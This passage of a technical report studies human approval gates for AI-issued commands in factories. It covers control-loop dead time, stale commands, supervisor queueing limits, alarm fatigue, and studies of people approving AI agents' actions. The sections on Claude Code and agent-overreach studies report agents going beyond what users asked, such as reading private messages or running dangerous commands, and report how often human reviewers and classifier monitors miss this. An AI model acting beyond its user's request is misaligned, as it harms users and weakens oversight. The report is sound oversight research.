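Here, k is how far the process eventually moves for one unit of control action. The time constant τ is how long the process takes to complete about 63% of that movement once it starts to respond. The dead time is θ, and τc is the response time the designer wants from the controlled process. A standard choice is τc = θ.

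For a process with a time constant of 60 seconds and a dead time of 5 seconds, the controller gain is (1/k) × 60/(5 + 5), or 6/k. If every correction has to wait 30 seconds for approval, the dead time becomes 35 seconds and the gain falls to (1/k) × 60/(35 + 35), or about 0.86/k, so the controller can correct only one-seventh as strongly.

With 35 seconds of dead time, even the simplest controller, whose correction is proportional to the present error, becomes unstable above a gain of about 3.4/k. If the gain were left at 6/k, the temperature would swing by larger and larger amounts until the equipment reached its limits.

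The wait also causes some harm that no tuning can remove, because a disturbance acts on the process for at least one dead time before any correction takes effect. If a sudden, lasting disturbance acts with the same 60-second time constant, it reaches 1 − e^(−θ/τ) of its full effect in that time, which is 8% for a dead time of 5 seconds and 44% for 35 seconds.

Slow processes lose much less, because the loss depends on how long the approval takes relative to the dead time the process already has. If τc always equals θ, an approval that takes a seconds multiplies the gain by θ/(θ + a). For a large furnace with a dead time of five minutes, a 30-second approval gives 300/330, so the controller keeps 91% of its gain.

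This calculation assumes that every correction passes through the gate, each approval takes about the same time, and the software keeps issuing new requests while earlier ones wait. If the gate handles only one request at a time, the controller can act only once every 30 seconds. Holding each value for that long has roughly the effect of another 15 seconds of dead time, which would reduce the gain to 0.6/k. The supervisor would also have to review 120 requests an hour. If approval times vary, the designer has to tune for the slow ones, or the loop may become unstable whenever the supervisor is busy.

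If the gate holds only set-points, as at the paint oven, the calculation does not apply to the PLC's own loop, because that loop keeps its original dead time and gain. However, if the AI system chooses each new set-point from the latest results, it forms a second, slower feedback loop around the first, and the approval adds dead time to that second loop. Google's cooling system worked in five-minute cycles, so a 30-second approval would probably have done little harm to control, though it would have added to the operators' workload. A single command, such as a line stop, is not part of a repeating loop, so the test of time available applies instead.

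### Parts made during the wait

Losses are easier to count on a line that makes separate parts. Suppose a drilling station makes 60 parts a minute, and an AI system with a camera finds that the holes are drifting off centre. It proposes moving the drill slightly, and the supervisor takes 45 seconds to approve. If the station keeps running, it makes 45 suspect parts that someone has to inspect or scrap. If it stops, the plant loses 45 parts of production. At four such requests an hour, the wait affects 180 of 3,600 parts, or 5% of output.

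Whether stopping or running on is cheaper depends on how often the AI system is right. If p is the probability that the drift is real, and a scrapped part costs €2 and a lost part €0.50 in profit, then running on for 45 parts costs 45 × €2 × p on average, and stopping costs 45 × €0.50. Stopping is therefore cheaper when p is above 25%. This calculation leaves out the cost of inspection and assumes a clean restart. In injection moulding, material left in the hot machine can degrade during a stop, and the first parts afterwards may also be scrap.

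Plants can reduce the losses caused by waiting for an approval in two ways. A conveyor can divert suspect parts to a side lane until the supervisor has decided, so parts that might have been scrapped are only briefly delayed. If 45 finished parts are stored ahead of the next station, the drill can stop for 45 seconds without interrupting anything downstream, and it can recover the lost output later if it has spare speed. Neither measure helps when a single movement does the damage, such as a robot arm hitting a fixture.

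### Commands that go stale

A command goes stale when the plant changes before the supervisor approves it. Suppose the request for 186 °C arrives while the supervisor is away. Ten minutes later, a colleague switches the line to thinner panels, which burn at 186 °C. The supervisor returns, reads a sensible explanation about humidity and approves the request. The request was correct when the software generated it, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

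The harm from a delay depends partly on the form of the command. A command to set the oven to 186 °C has the same result whenever it runs, but the result of a relative command, such as raising the temperature by 6 °C, depends on the starting point. If a colleague raises the oven to 184 °C by hand while the relative command awaits approval, the command will take it to 190 °C. A relative command can also make its change twice if the supervisor clicks again or the network resends the message. Absolute values are safer for commands that have to wait, and a unique number on each request lets the PLC ignore duplicates.

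An expiry time limits how old a command can get. A designer can choose one by estimating how fast the ideal setting changes. If the ideal oven temperature drifts by 0.2 °C a minute and an error of 2 °C is acceptable, the request should expire after ten minutes. The clock has to start at the sensor reading, because a request that spent four minutes in a slow data system is already four minutes old when it appears on the screen.

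A request also has a deadline for approval to be fully effective, which may come sooner. In the oven example, 480 seconds were available and the oven needed 300 of them, so the command had to go out within 180 seconds to save the first panels. Approval after that still helps later panels, but the supervisor should know that the first ones are probably lost. The screen could show both deadlines. If a request expires unanswered, the plant's response should depend on the class of command.

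Expiry times do not protect against sudden changes. The switch to thinner panels could have come one minute after the request, well inside a ten-minute limit. The software therefore also needs to recheck the conditions at the moment of execution. Before it writes 186 °C to the PLC, it can confirm that:

- the set-point is still 180 °C
- the same product is in the oven
- humidity is within a stated range of the original reading
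- nobody has switched the oven to manual control
- no new alarm has appeared

If any check fails, the software should cancel the command and issue a new request that shows what has changed. It should not replace 186 °C with 184 °C, because the supervisor never approved 184 °C. A designer who wants that flexibility can request approval for a range, such as any set-point from 183 to 187 °C for the next half hour.

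On fast equipment, the PLC should do the final recheck of plant conditions. If a server does it and the command takes two seconds to reach the PLC, the plant can change in that time. If the recheck's tolerances are very narrow, ordinary fluctuations will cancel many approvals and send the supervisor the same question again, but wide tolerances will let stale commands through. Even a well-tuned recheck covers only what the sensors measure, so it would miss a new burner nozzle that nobody had entered in the system.

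### Which processes can wait

The table below rates six common kinds of process by how much time they leave for approval. The times are rough engineering estimates and vary widely between machines. "Impossible" means a person cannot answer before the command is too late, "costly" means waiting regularly loses product or output, and "harmless" means an ordinary wait makes little difference. The ratings apply to routine commands. An emergency stop should not wait for approval in any of these processes.

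| Process | Time before a late command causes a loss | Approval by consent | What a person can usefully approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control, such as robot paths | Milliseconds | Impossible | The program and the limits on speed and force, before the run |
| Welding | Fractions of a second during a weld, seconds to minutes between welds | Impossible during a weld, costly between welds | The weld settings for the next part |
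| Injection moulding | One machine cycle, often 10 to 60 seconds | Costly | Changes that take effect from a later cycle |
| Furnace set-points | Minutes to hours | Usually harmless, costly when sensitive product is already inside | Each new set-point, with an expiry time and a recheck |
| Batch recipes | Hours before a batch starts, often minutes once it is running | Harmless before the start, costly during the batch | The recipe for the next batch |
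| Production scheduling | Hours to days | Harmless, except after a breakdown | The whole schedule |

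## How many requests can one supervisor review?

A supervisor who needs 40 seconds for each review could in theory answer 90 requests an hour. The practical limit is lower, often much lower, because requests arrive unevenly, many have deadlines, and the supervisor has other work. The best evidence on that limit comes from process plants, which have counted alarms for decades, and from experiments in simulated control rooms. A simple queueing calculation helps connect the two.

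### Alarm benchmarks and what they rest on

The main guides to alarm systems are EEMUA 191 and an American standard, ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their benchmarks for one operator's console. The target is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes. An average of two in ten minutes is rated sub-optimal, and anything higher is rated poor. An alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

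These numbers come mostly from experience. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, traces the first widely used benchmarks to the 1999 edition of EEMUA 191 and notes that they had changed little since. The companies on the committees that wrote the guides based the targets largely on what had worked in their own plants. VanCamp calls for more human-factors research to validate the targets, even though he sat on the ISA-18.2 committee and worked for Emerson, a supplier of control systems, and so had little reason to downplay them.

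The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target by saying that an operator takes ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. If operators handled alarms one at a time, the target rate of six an hour would fill the whole hour. An hour's alarms at VanCamp's maximum manageable rate of 12 an hour would take two hours. Presumably operators handle one alarm while they wait for the process to respond to the previous one, so the ten minutes include waiting and the hands-on work may take much less.

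The IChemE Safety Centre also warns that its benchmarks suit large process plants with a central control room, and that smaller plants and other industries may have to adjust them. A line lead who walks the floor and checks a tablet now and then could well be able to review fewer requests than a control-room operator.

### The alarm rates that operators face

Many plants have had alarm rates far above the target. The Energy Institute's briefing note *Alarm handling* (2011) compares industry averages with the EEMUA recommendation. The fourth column of the table below converts the note's daily figures to ten-minute rates.

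| Industry | Average per ten minutes | Average per day | Daily average converted to ten minutes | Peak in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 1 | 144 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 6 | 1,200 | 8.3 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 9 | 1,500 | 10.4 | 180 |
| Power | 8 | 2,000 | 13.9 | 350 |
| Other | 5 | 900 | 6.3 | 180 |

The second and fourth columns should match, but they agree only for the recommendation. Perhaps the two sets of averages cover different plants or periods. The note credits the table to Matrikon, a supplier of alarm software, and gives no survey date. Since the note dates from 2011, the averages are at least 15 years old, and plants may have improved. The averages are good enough to show that typical rates were several times the target, but they are not a reliable measure of what is normal today.

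Operators can start ignoring alarms at rates well below these averages. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant at Longford in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to the Energy Institute, investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day, or only two or three every ten minutes. During one incident, the operators received 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute, which would take almost 12 hours.

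The best-known British case is the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours beforehand, and HSE cites the accident as evidence that poorly designed alarm systems contribute to major accidents. Five hours would be ample time for an approval in most of the processes in the previous section, but it does not guarantee a considered decision if operators spend it dealing with alarms.

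The Energy Institute says that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. If a supervisor abandoned a list of approval requests in the same way, a system that requires approval for each command would block even the useful ones, and a system that runs commands unless the supervisor objects would run all of them without review.

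### Does a request weigh more than an alarm?

ISA-18.2, as VanCamp quotes it, defines an alarm as an indication of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. A request to cool an overheating reactor fits that definition, but a request to lower an oven's temperature to save gas does not. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of EEMUA 191, treats prompts and alerts separately from alarms. Most approval requests probably belong with the prompts.

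Keeping alarms and requests apart on screen makes sense, because VanCamp lists prompts and reminders among the common causes of excessive alarm rates. But both need the same person's attention. A plant that already has two alarms every ten minutes has used up its allowance before the AI system sends any requests, and counting alarms and requests separately would hide this.

A request can be harder to judge than an alarm, even though it comes with a diagnosis and a remedy. The supervisor has to decide whether the proposed action is right, whereas an operator responding to an alarm only has to find one that works. Judging the proposal properly means considering what else could be wrong and what else could be done. For an operator who knows the plant, that may take longer than acting directly.

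The limit also depends heavily on whether the supervisor monitors each command after approving it. If the supervisor watches the process until the command has taken effect, a request could need attention for as long as an alarm does, and the alarm target of six an hour is a reasonable starting point. If the supervisor answers and moves on, 40-second reviews allow up to 90 requests an hour. Before setting a limit, a plant therefore has to decide whether the supervisor or the software will follow up each command.

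### Working out the queue

Queueing theory shows how long requests wait when they arrive at irregular times. Let λ be the average number of requests per minute, and μ the number that the supervisor could review per minute without a break. With an average of 40 seconds per review, μ is 1.5. The simplest model, known as M/M/1, assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times also vary at random. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is then:

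mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

The share of requests still unanswered after t minutes is:

share late = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

At one request a minute, the mean time for waiting and review is 1/(1.5 − 1), or two minutes, and e^(−0.5), or 61%, of requests miss a one-minute deadline. Although the supervisor spends an average of only 40 seconds of each minute on reviews, delays build up because some requests arrive close together and one slow review holds up all those behind it.

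The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. The three-minute deadline comes from the paint oven, where the command for 186 °C had to go out within that time to save the first panels.

| Requests | Share of time spent on reviews | Mean time to an answer | Miss a one-minute deadline | Miss a three-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten minutes | 7% | 43 s | 25% | 1.5% |
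| One every five minutes | 13% | 46 s | 27% | 2% |
| One every two minutes | 33% | 60 s | 37% | 5% |
| One a minute | 67% | 2 min | 61% | 22% |
| Five every four minutes | 83% | 4 min | 78% | 47% |

The mean time doubles between the last two rows, although the number of requests rises by only a quarter. At 90 requests an hour, the supposed maximum, the queue would keep growing and the formula would give no finite mean time.

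A designer can also calculate the highest acceptable request rate from the deadline. For 95% of requests to get an answer within d minutes, (μ − λ)d must be at least 3, so λ can be at most μ − 3/d. With a three-minute deadline, that is 0.5 requests a minute, or 30 an hour. The limit falls to zero if the deadline is two minutes, because about 5% of reviews would take longer than that even without a queue.

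That last result depends heavily on how much review times vary. In the M/M/1 model, many reviews are short and a few are very long, and 22% take more than a minute even without a queue. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, only 7% of requests would miss the one-minute deadline at one request every five minutes, but 53% would still miss it at one request a minute. A plant with few requests therefore gains most from preventing long reviews, perhaps by showing the needed readings on the same screen, while a plant with many requests has to reduce the number of requests.

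The model also assumes that the supervisor is always at the screen, answers requests in order and does nothing else, but few supervisors work that way. If other duties take up half of the supervisor's time, we can roughly approximate the effect by halving μ to 0.75. At one request every five minutes, the mean time then rises from 46 seconds to 1.8 minutes, and 58% of requests miss the one-minute deadline. At one request a minute, requests would arrive faster than the supervisor could answer them.

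At one request a minute, adding a second supervisor cuts the mean time from 120 seconds to 45 if both share a single queue. If each takes half of the machines instead, the mean time falls only to 60 seconds, because one person may be idle while the other has a backlog. A shared queue works only if both people know all the machines well enough to judge the requests.

### Bursts and repeats

Assuming random arrivals is optimistic, because one disturbance often causes many alarms. In an example from VanCamp, an operator received 16.5 alarms an hour overall, with 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 at other times. These rates imply that floods took up about 9% of the time and accounted for about 57% of the alarms.

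If those alarms had been approval requests, their overall rate would suggest a mean time of just 49 seconds. During a flood, however, requests would arrive faster than the 90 an hour the supervisor can review, and the backlog would grow until the flood ended. More than half of the requests would arrive during floods, so the mean would not reflect the conditions under which most requests arrived.

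For example, if ten requests arrive together and each takes 40 seconds to review, the supervisor answers only the first within a minute. The(last) request is answered after 6 minutes 40 seconds. A plant could have one such burst an hour and still report an average of one request every six minutes, which looks manageable in the table.

AI systems will probably send requests in bursts too. A new batch of raw material can change the best settings for several machines at once, and a faulty sensor can cause errors in every model that uses it. The same events can set off ordinary alarms, so the requests may arrive when the supervisor is busiest. A trial during a quiet week is therefore poor evidence of whether one person is enough. A better test is to replay the records of the plant's worst recent upset and count the requests the AI system would have sent.

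A few sources can also take up most of a supervisor's time. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity. One of them sounded 921 times in seven days, about once every 11 minutes. That alarm alone nearly reached the total rate recommended for an operator. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%, and the average alarm rate fell by 26%.

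An AI system could repeat the same request if a reading hovered around the point at which the model changes its advice. The supervisor might reject a move to 186 °C and receive the same request two minutes later. Holding back a rejected request until conditions have clearly changed would save the supervisor time without taking away any real decision.

### How busy a supervisor can be

Human-factors researchers often describe workload as utilisation, the share of time that a person is busy with tasks. A common rule of thumb is that performance starts to fall when utilisation exceeds about 70%. The rule is associated mainly with Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied people supervising several unmanned vehicles in simulations. Directing vehicles differs in many ways from judging set-points, so the figure is at best a rough guide for a control room.

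Even if the 70% limit holds for approvals, a supervisor who stays within it can still miss deadlines. At one request a minute, the supervisor is busy 67% of the time, but 61% of requests take longer than a minute.

In robotics, if each robot works alone for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time I, one person can run at most N/I + 1 robots, because the person can serve the others while the first one works. By the same formula, if each production line runs for ten minutes between requests and each request needs 40 seconds of attention, one supervisor can handle at most 600/40 + 1, or 16, lines.

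A limit of 16 lines leaves the supervisor no spare time and assumes that requests never overlap. Each line takes up 40 of every 640 seconds of the supervisor's time, or about 6%, so keeping the supervisor busy no more than 70% of the time would allow 11 lines. If requests arrive at random, about half would still wait more than a minute for an answer, so even 11 lines would be too many for commands with one-minute deadlines.

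### Workload in simulated control rooms

These calculations assume the supervisor works at a fixed average speed. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin, tested how people cope when an AI system advises them during a plant upset. The researchers split 92 volunteers, mostly chemical-engineering students, into four equal groups and asked them to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87 of the volunteers.

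The first group had a plain alarm list and paper procedures. The second also had alarms ranked by priority, and the third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth group had all this plus an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. Participants had to acknowledge its suggestions and then carry them out by hand, so the system only made recommendations and held no commands for approval.

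Each participant faced three faults. Two concerned the pressure in a methanol tank and caused few alarms. The third was a cooling failure that set off an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

In the two simpler scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures and had fewer alarms. In the flood, the only statistically significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but its results don't support the idea that AI advice enables an overloaded operator to cope.

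Ranking the alarms, a much simpler measure, may have helped more. During the alarm flood, participants with ranked alarms failed less often than those with a plain list (p = 0.034). This is weak evidence, because Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests between those two groups, and chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) measured workload in 47 participants from the same project, some with the AI system and some without. They used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The AI group reported a lower workload on average, but in the alarm flood its reported workload rose and its control adjustments became less accurate.

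The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness, which is how well people understood what the plant was doing and what would happen next. This could matter more than workload at an approval gate, because a supervisor needs that understanding to recognise a wrong command. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) reports the same trade-off between workload and awareness, but it comes from the same research programme, so it adds little independent support.

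The evidence on workload is weaker than the evidence on speed. Abbas and colleagues chart the average differences between groups, but the significance tests they report are for correlations between measures. Their group sizes, 23 and 25, also add up to 48 instead of 47. AI advice plausibly makes a simple upset feel easier, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Observers' notes from the experiment show why the queueing model overestimates how many requests a supervisor can review. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants did not notice the AI system's suggestions at once and that many overlooked the acknowledgement step. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI system only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes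 thought that the two conflicted and stopped using the AI system. A real supervisor may therefore leave a request unanswered for reasons unrelated to the length of the queue.

During the alarm flood, an experimenter playing the supervisor told participants to focus only on the reactor alarm, and none did. Telling a busy person to handle important requests first may work no better if the unimportant ones stay on the screen.

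Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict when a participant was about to fail, using process readings, alarm records and the participant's actions on screen. They report 95.8% accuracy in the flood scenario. An approval gate could use a warning like this to pass requests to a second person before the first is overwhelmed. The model would probably be less accurate in a working plant, with faults and people that were not in its training data.

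The participants were mostly students with an hour of training, so experienced operators might have coped better. But *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) used heart monitors, eye-tracking glasses and questionnaires to study operators of Australia's electricity market, and found that these professionals also had a higher mental load during unexpected events than in normal operation. Part of the load came from having to look back and forth across seven screens and search for the right procedure among hundreds of documents.

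Reviews are therefore likely to slow down just as requests become more frequent. If the average review lengthens from 40 to 60 seconds, one request a minute takes up all of the supervisor's time, and the queue grows for as long as the upset lasts.

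## What do repeated requests do to a supervisor's attention?

A supervisor with enough time for every request may still stop reading them properly. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention and response that occurs when people receive many requests or alarms and most need no action. Hardly anyone has studied it in supervisors who approve commands in factories, so the evidence comes mainly from studies of software agents, hospital wards and laboratory search tasks.

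At least four processes can make a supervisor less attentive to repeated requests. People respond less to something that keeps repeating (habituation), discount a signal that is usually false (the cry-wolf effect), become less vigilant during a long watch, and miss things that rarely occur. These processes need different remedies. For instance, changing how requests look may counter habituation, but it won't reduce a high rate of false alarms.

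### A dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first, which creates an approval gate much like the one at the paint oven. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of how people perform at such a gate.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

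The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. A classifier, a separate AI model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers and the classifier both blocked 137 of the commands. The classifier alone blocked 800, the testers alone blocked 6, and neither blocked the other 110. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands the classifier let through, they would have caught 6, raising the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer may catch more than this, because someone who sees only a few requests might read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

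Testers also blocked the dangerous command less often in long sessions, with the rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would explain part of the fall. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in the later group or how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

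Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier and published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides some of the missing data. The version it describes blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

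The testers had no stake in the code and no physical process was at risk, so approving without much thought had no consequences for them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on his blog, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is a better solution than constant approvals but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the system resists attacks hidden in web pages and files.

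In ordinary use, rather than an artificial setting, users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. The 97% does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer of a system that is right 97% of the time would approve the same share. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users will reject some kinds of request, although a plan also gives them more to disagree about, including matters of taste.

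Many users stop approving each command themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands through, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval in 80 of 290 user reports about agents and files. Plant operators usually can't change the control software themselves, but they can ask the engineers to.

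### Smaller independent tests

Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment independently. Two smaller studies by outside researchers come fairly close, and people did better in both.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who judged every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Approval varied widely by action. An unrequested phone call to the airport was allowed by 30 of the 34, but a public post about the trip by only 7. Some may have allowed the call because they were glad of it, not because they overlooked it.

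In the same study, another 44 people saw only ten requests, because a model had approved eight harmless ones on its own. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, which was no visible improvement over the longer list. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show much about fatigue over a shift. Still, a plant shouldn't assume that supervisors who get fewer requests will read the remaining ones more closely.

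Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 who had only a plain approval prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Another 20, who had the best of four displays, blocked 76% and took a median of 33 seconds. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done several steps earlier, so part of the failure under the plain prompt came from missing information rather than inattention.

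| Study | People judging single requests | Wrong requests shown to each person | Wrong requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 34 paid participants | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The participants in the two smaller studies only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were also trying to get coding work done. A factory supervisor who is handling alarms and trying to meet a production target is probably more like the testers in this respect. The participants also saw wrong requests far more often than the testers did. Based on research on rare targets, this would be expected to help them notice such requests.

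### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that repeats without consequence. At an approval gate, a supervisor might read the first few requests in full and approve them without anything bad happening. Because the window always looks the same and the button is always in the same place, the sight of the window may eventually be enough to prompt a click. A dangerous command shown in that window would then get as little attention as the harmless ones just before it.

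In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Self-reports like these are good evidence that the experience is common, but they give little indication of how many errors result. The best available figure is Anthropic's drop from 17% to 5%, but it compares different people, and habituation is only one possible cause.

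A plant could test whether its supervisors are habituated or tired by changing how the requests look. Habituation is a weakened response to a particular stimulus and tends to lift when that stimulus changes, whereas a tired supervisor stays tired whatever the screen looks like. If a redesigned request window restores careful reading for a week and the effect then fades, the earlier inattention was probably habituation.

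It is also unclear whether the number of requests matters or the time spent on them. At 40 requests an hour, a supervisor reaches 50 requests after 75 minutes. At six an hour, reaching 50 takes more than eight hours, with pauses of about ten minutes that may be long enough for attention to recover. Anthropic's data can't separate the two effects because coding prompts often follow each other quickly.

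### False alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a learned habit of dismissing a signal that is usually wrong, and it is partly rational. If one alarm in a hundred needs action, an operator who investigates every alarm makes 99 wasted trips for each useful one. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) argues that submarine crews who watch for cyber-attacks have similar reason to dismiss a display given its history, but that doing so is catastrophic when a real attack arrives. The paper presents no measurements of its own.

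Some of the best field data, including response times, come from hospitals. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, used 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital, filmed in 2012 and 2013. The equipment sounded 5,070 alarms, about 24 an hour. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the general ward needed no action.

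The researchers then timed how long a potentially critical alarm sounded before a nurse came in or looked through the door or window, counting only alarms that began with no staff in the room. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward, where a quarter of the responses took more than 22 minutes. In both units, nurses responded more slowly when the same patient's equipment had produced more needless alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers grouped these counts as fewer than 30, 30 to 79, and 80 or more.

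Either alert fatigue or workload could explain the pattern. A patient whose monitors sound 80 times in two hours may need more care, and the sample was too small to adjust for that. Nurses also know their patients and may correctly guess that an alarm needs no action. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* summarises a larger study of 38 nurses, which covered 551 hours and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 needed action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists time already spent working, fatigue, the number of patients per nurse and how ill the patient was among the factors that affected response time.

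Telling staff to take alarms seriously seems to help only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms, for example by silencing them without looking for the cause. After the hospital introduced a manual on handling alarms, the figure was still 53%. Staff at the Longford process plant also routinely ignored alarms.

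These results don't apply directly to an approval gate, because ignoring an alarm leaves the danger in place, while ignoring a request under approval by consent only blocks the command. The easy way to clear a request is to approve it. Cry-wolf behaviour at a gate may therefore appear as very fast approvals, which a count of unanswered requests would miss.

The effect should be worst where the system marks certain requests as risky. If 99 of every 100 marked requests turn out to be harmless, the mark soon becomes meaningless to the supervisor, and the one risky request looks like the other 99.

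### Long watches

Psychologists use the term vigilance for the ability to keep watching for an infrequent signal. Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment in the 1940s to study why radar operators missed echoes late in a watch. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move in small, regular steps around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it jumped a double step. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

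Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such vigilance experiments with screening work, in which an X-ray stays on the screen until the specialist moves on. A request under approval by consent also stays on the screen, so a supervisor whose mind drifts for a minute answers a minute late but can still read the whole request.

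A lapse in attention matters more under approval by exception. If the paint oven's new temperature takes effect after a two-minute countdown, a supervisor whose attention drifts for those two minutes has in effect approved it. A lapse also lets a faulty command keep running when the supervisor is supposed to notice the fault. Vigilance research is therefore a stronger argument against approval by exception, especially on a quiet night shift.

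In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, keeping a request on the screen gives only partial protection, because a supervisor can look straight at it while thinking about something else.

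### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects against a noisy background. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, although the tools were no harder to see.

One explanation is that searchers learn when to stop. After dozens of images without a tool, a quick "no" has nearly always been correct, so they spend less time on each image. In a later experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes, which suggests that they sometimes answered before they had finished thinking. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn in other experiments, and *Individual differences predict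 low prevalence visual search performance* recounts an earlier attempt with seven remedies, including a second searcher and forced slower answers. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised the number of false alarms.

Experts also miss more targets when the targets are rare. In an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, which *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises, specialists missed 30% of cancers when these were as rare as in normal screening and 12% of the same cancers when they were common. People seem to miss even more when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players searched luggage for banned items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of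 those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

A good industrial AI system would make wrong commands similarly rare. If 1% of its commands are wrong and the supervisor reviews 40 an hour, the supervisor will see a wrong one every two and a half hours on average. At 0.1%, the supervisor will see one about every three eight-hour shifts.

The plant may still be better off with the more accurate system. Suppose Wolfe's percentages applied to requests. If half of 10,000 requests were wrong, the supervisor would miss 7% of 5,000, or 350 wrong commands. If only 1% were wrong, the supervisor would miss 30% of 100, or 30. But the 10,000 reviews would then catch only 70 wrong commands, compared with 4,650 when half were wrong. At 40 seconds a review, the supervisor would spend about 95 minutes reading for each wrong command caught.

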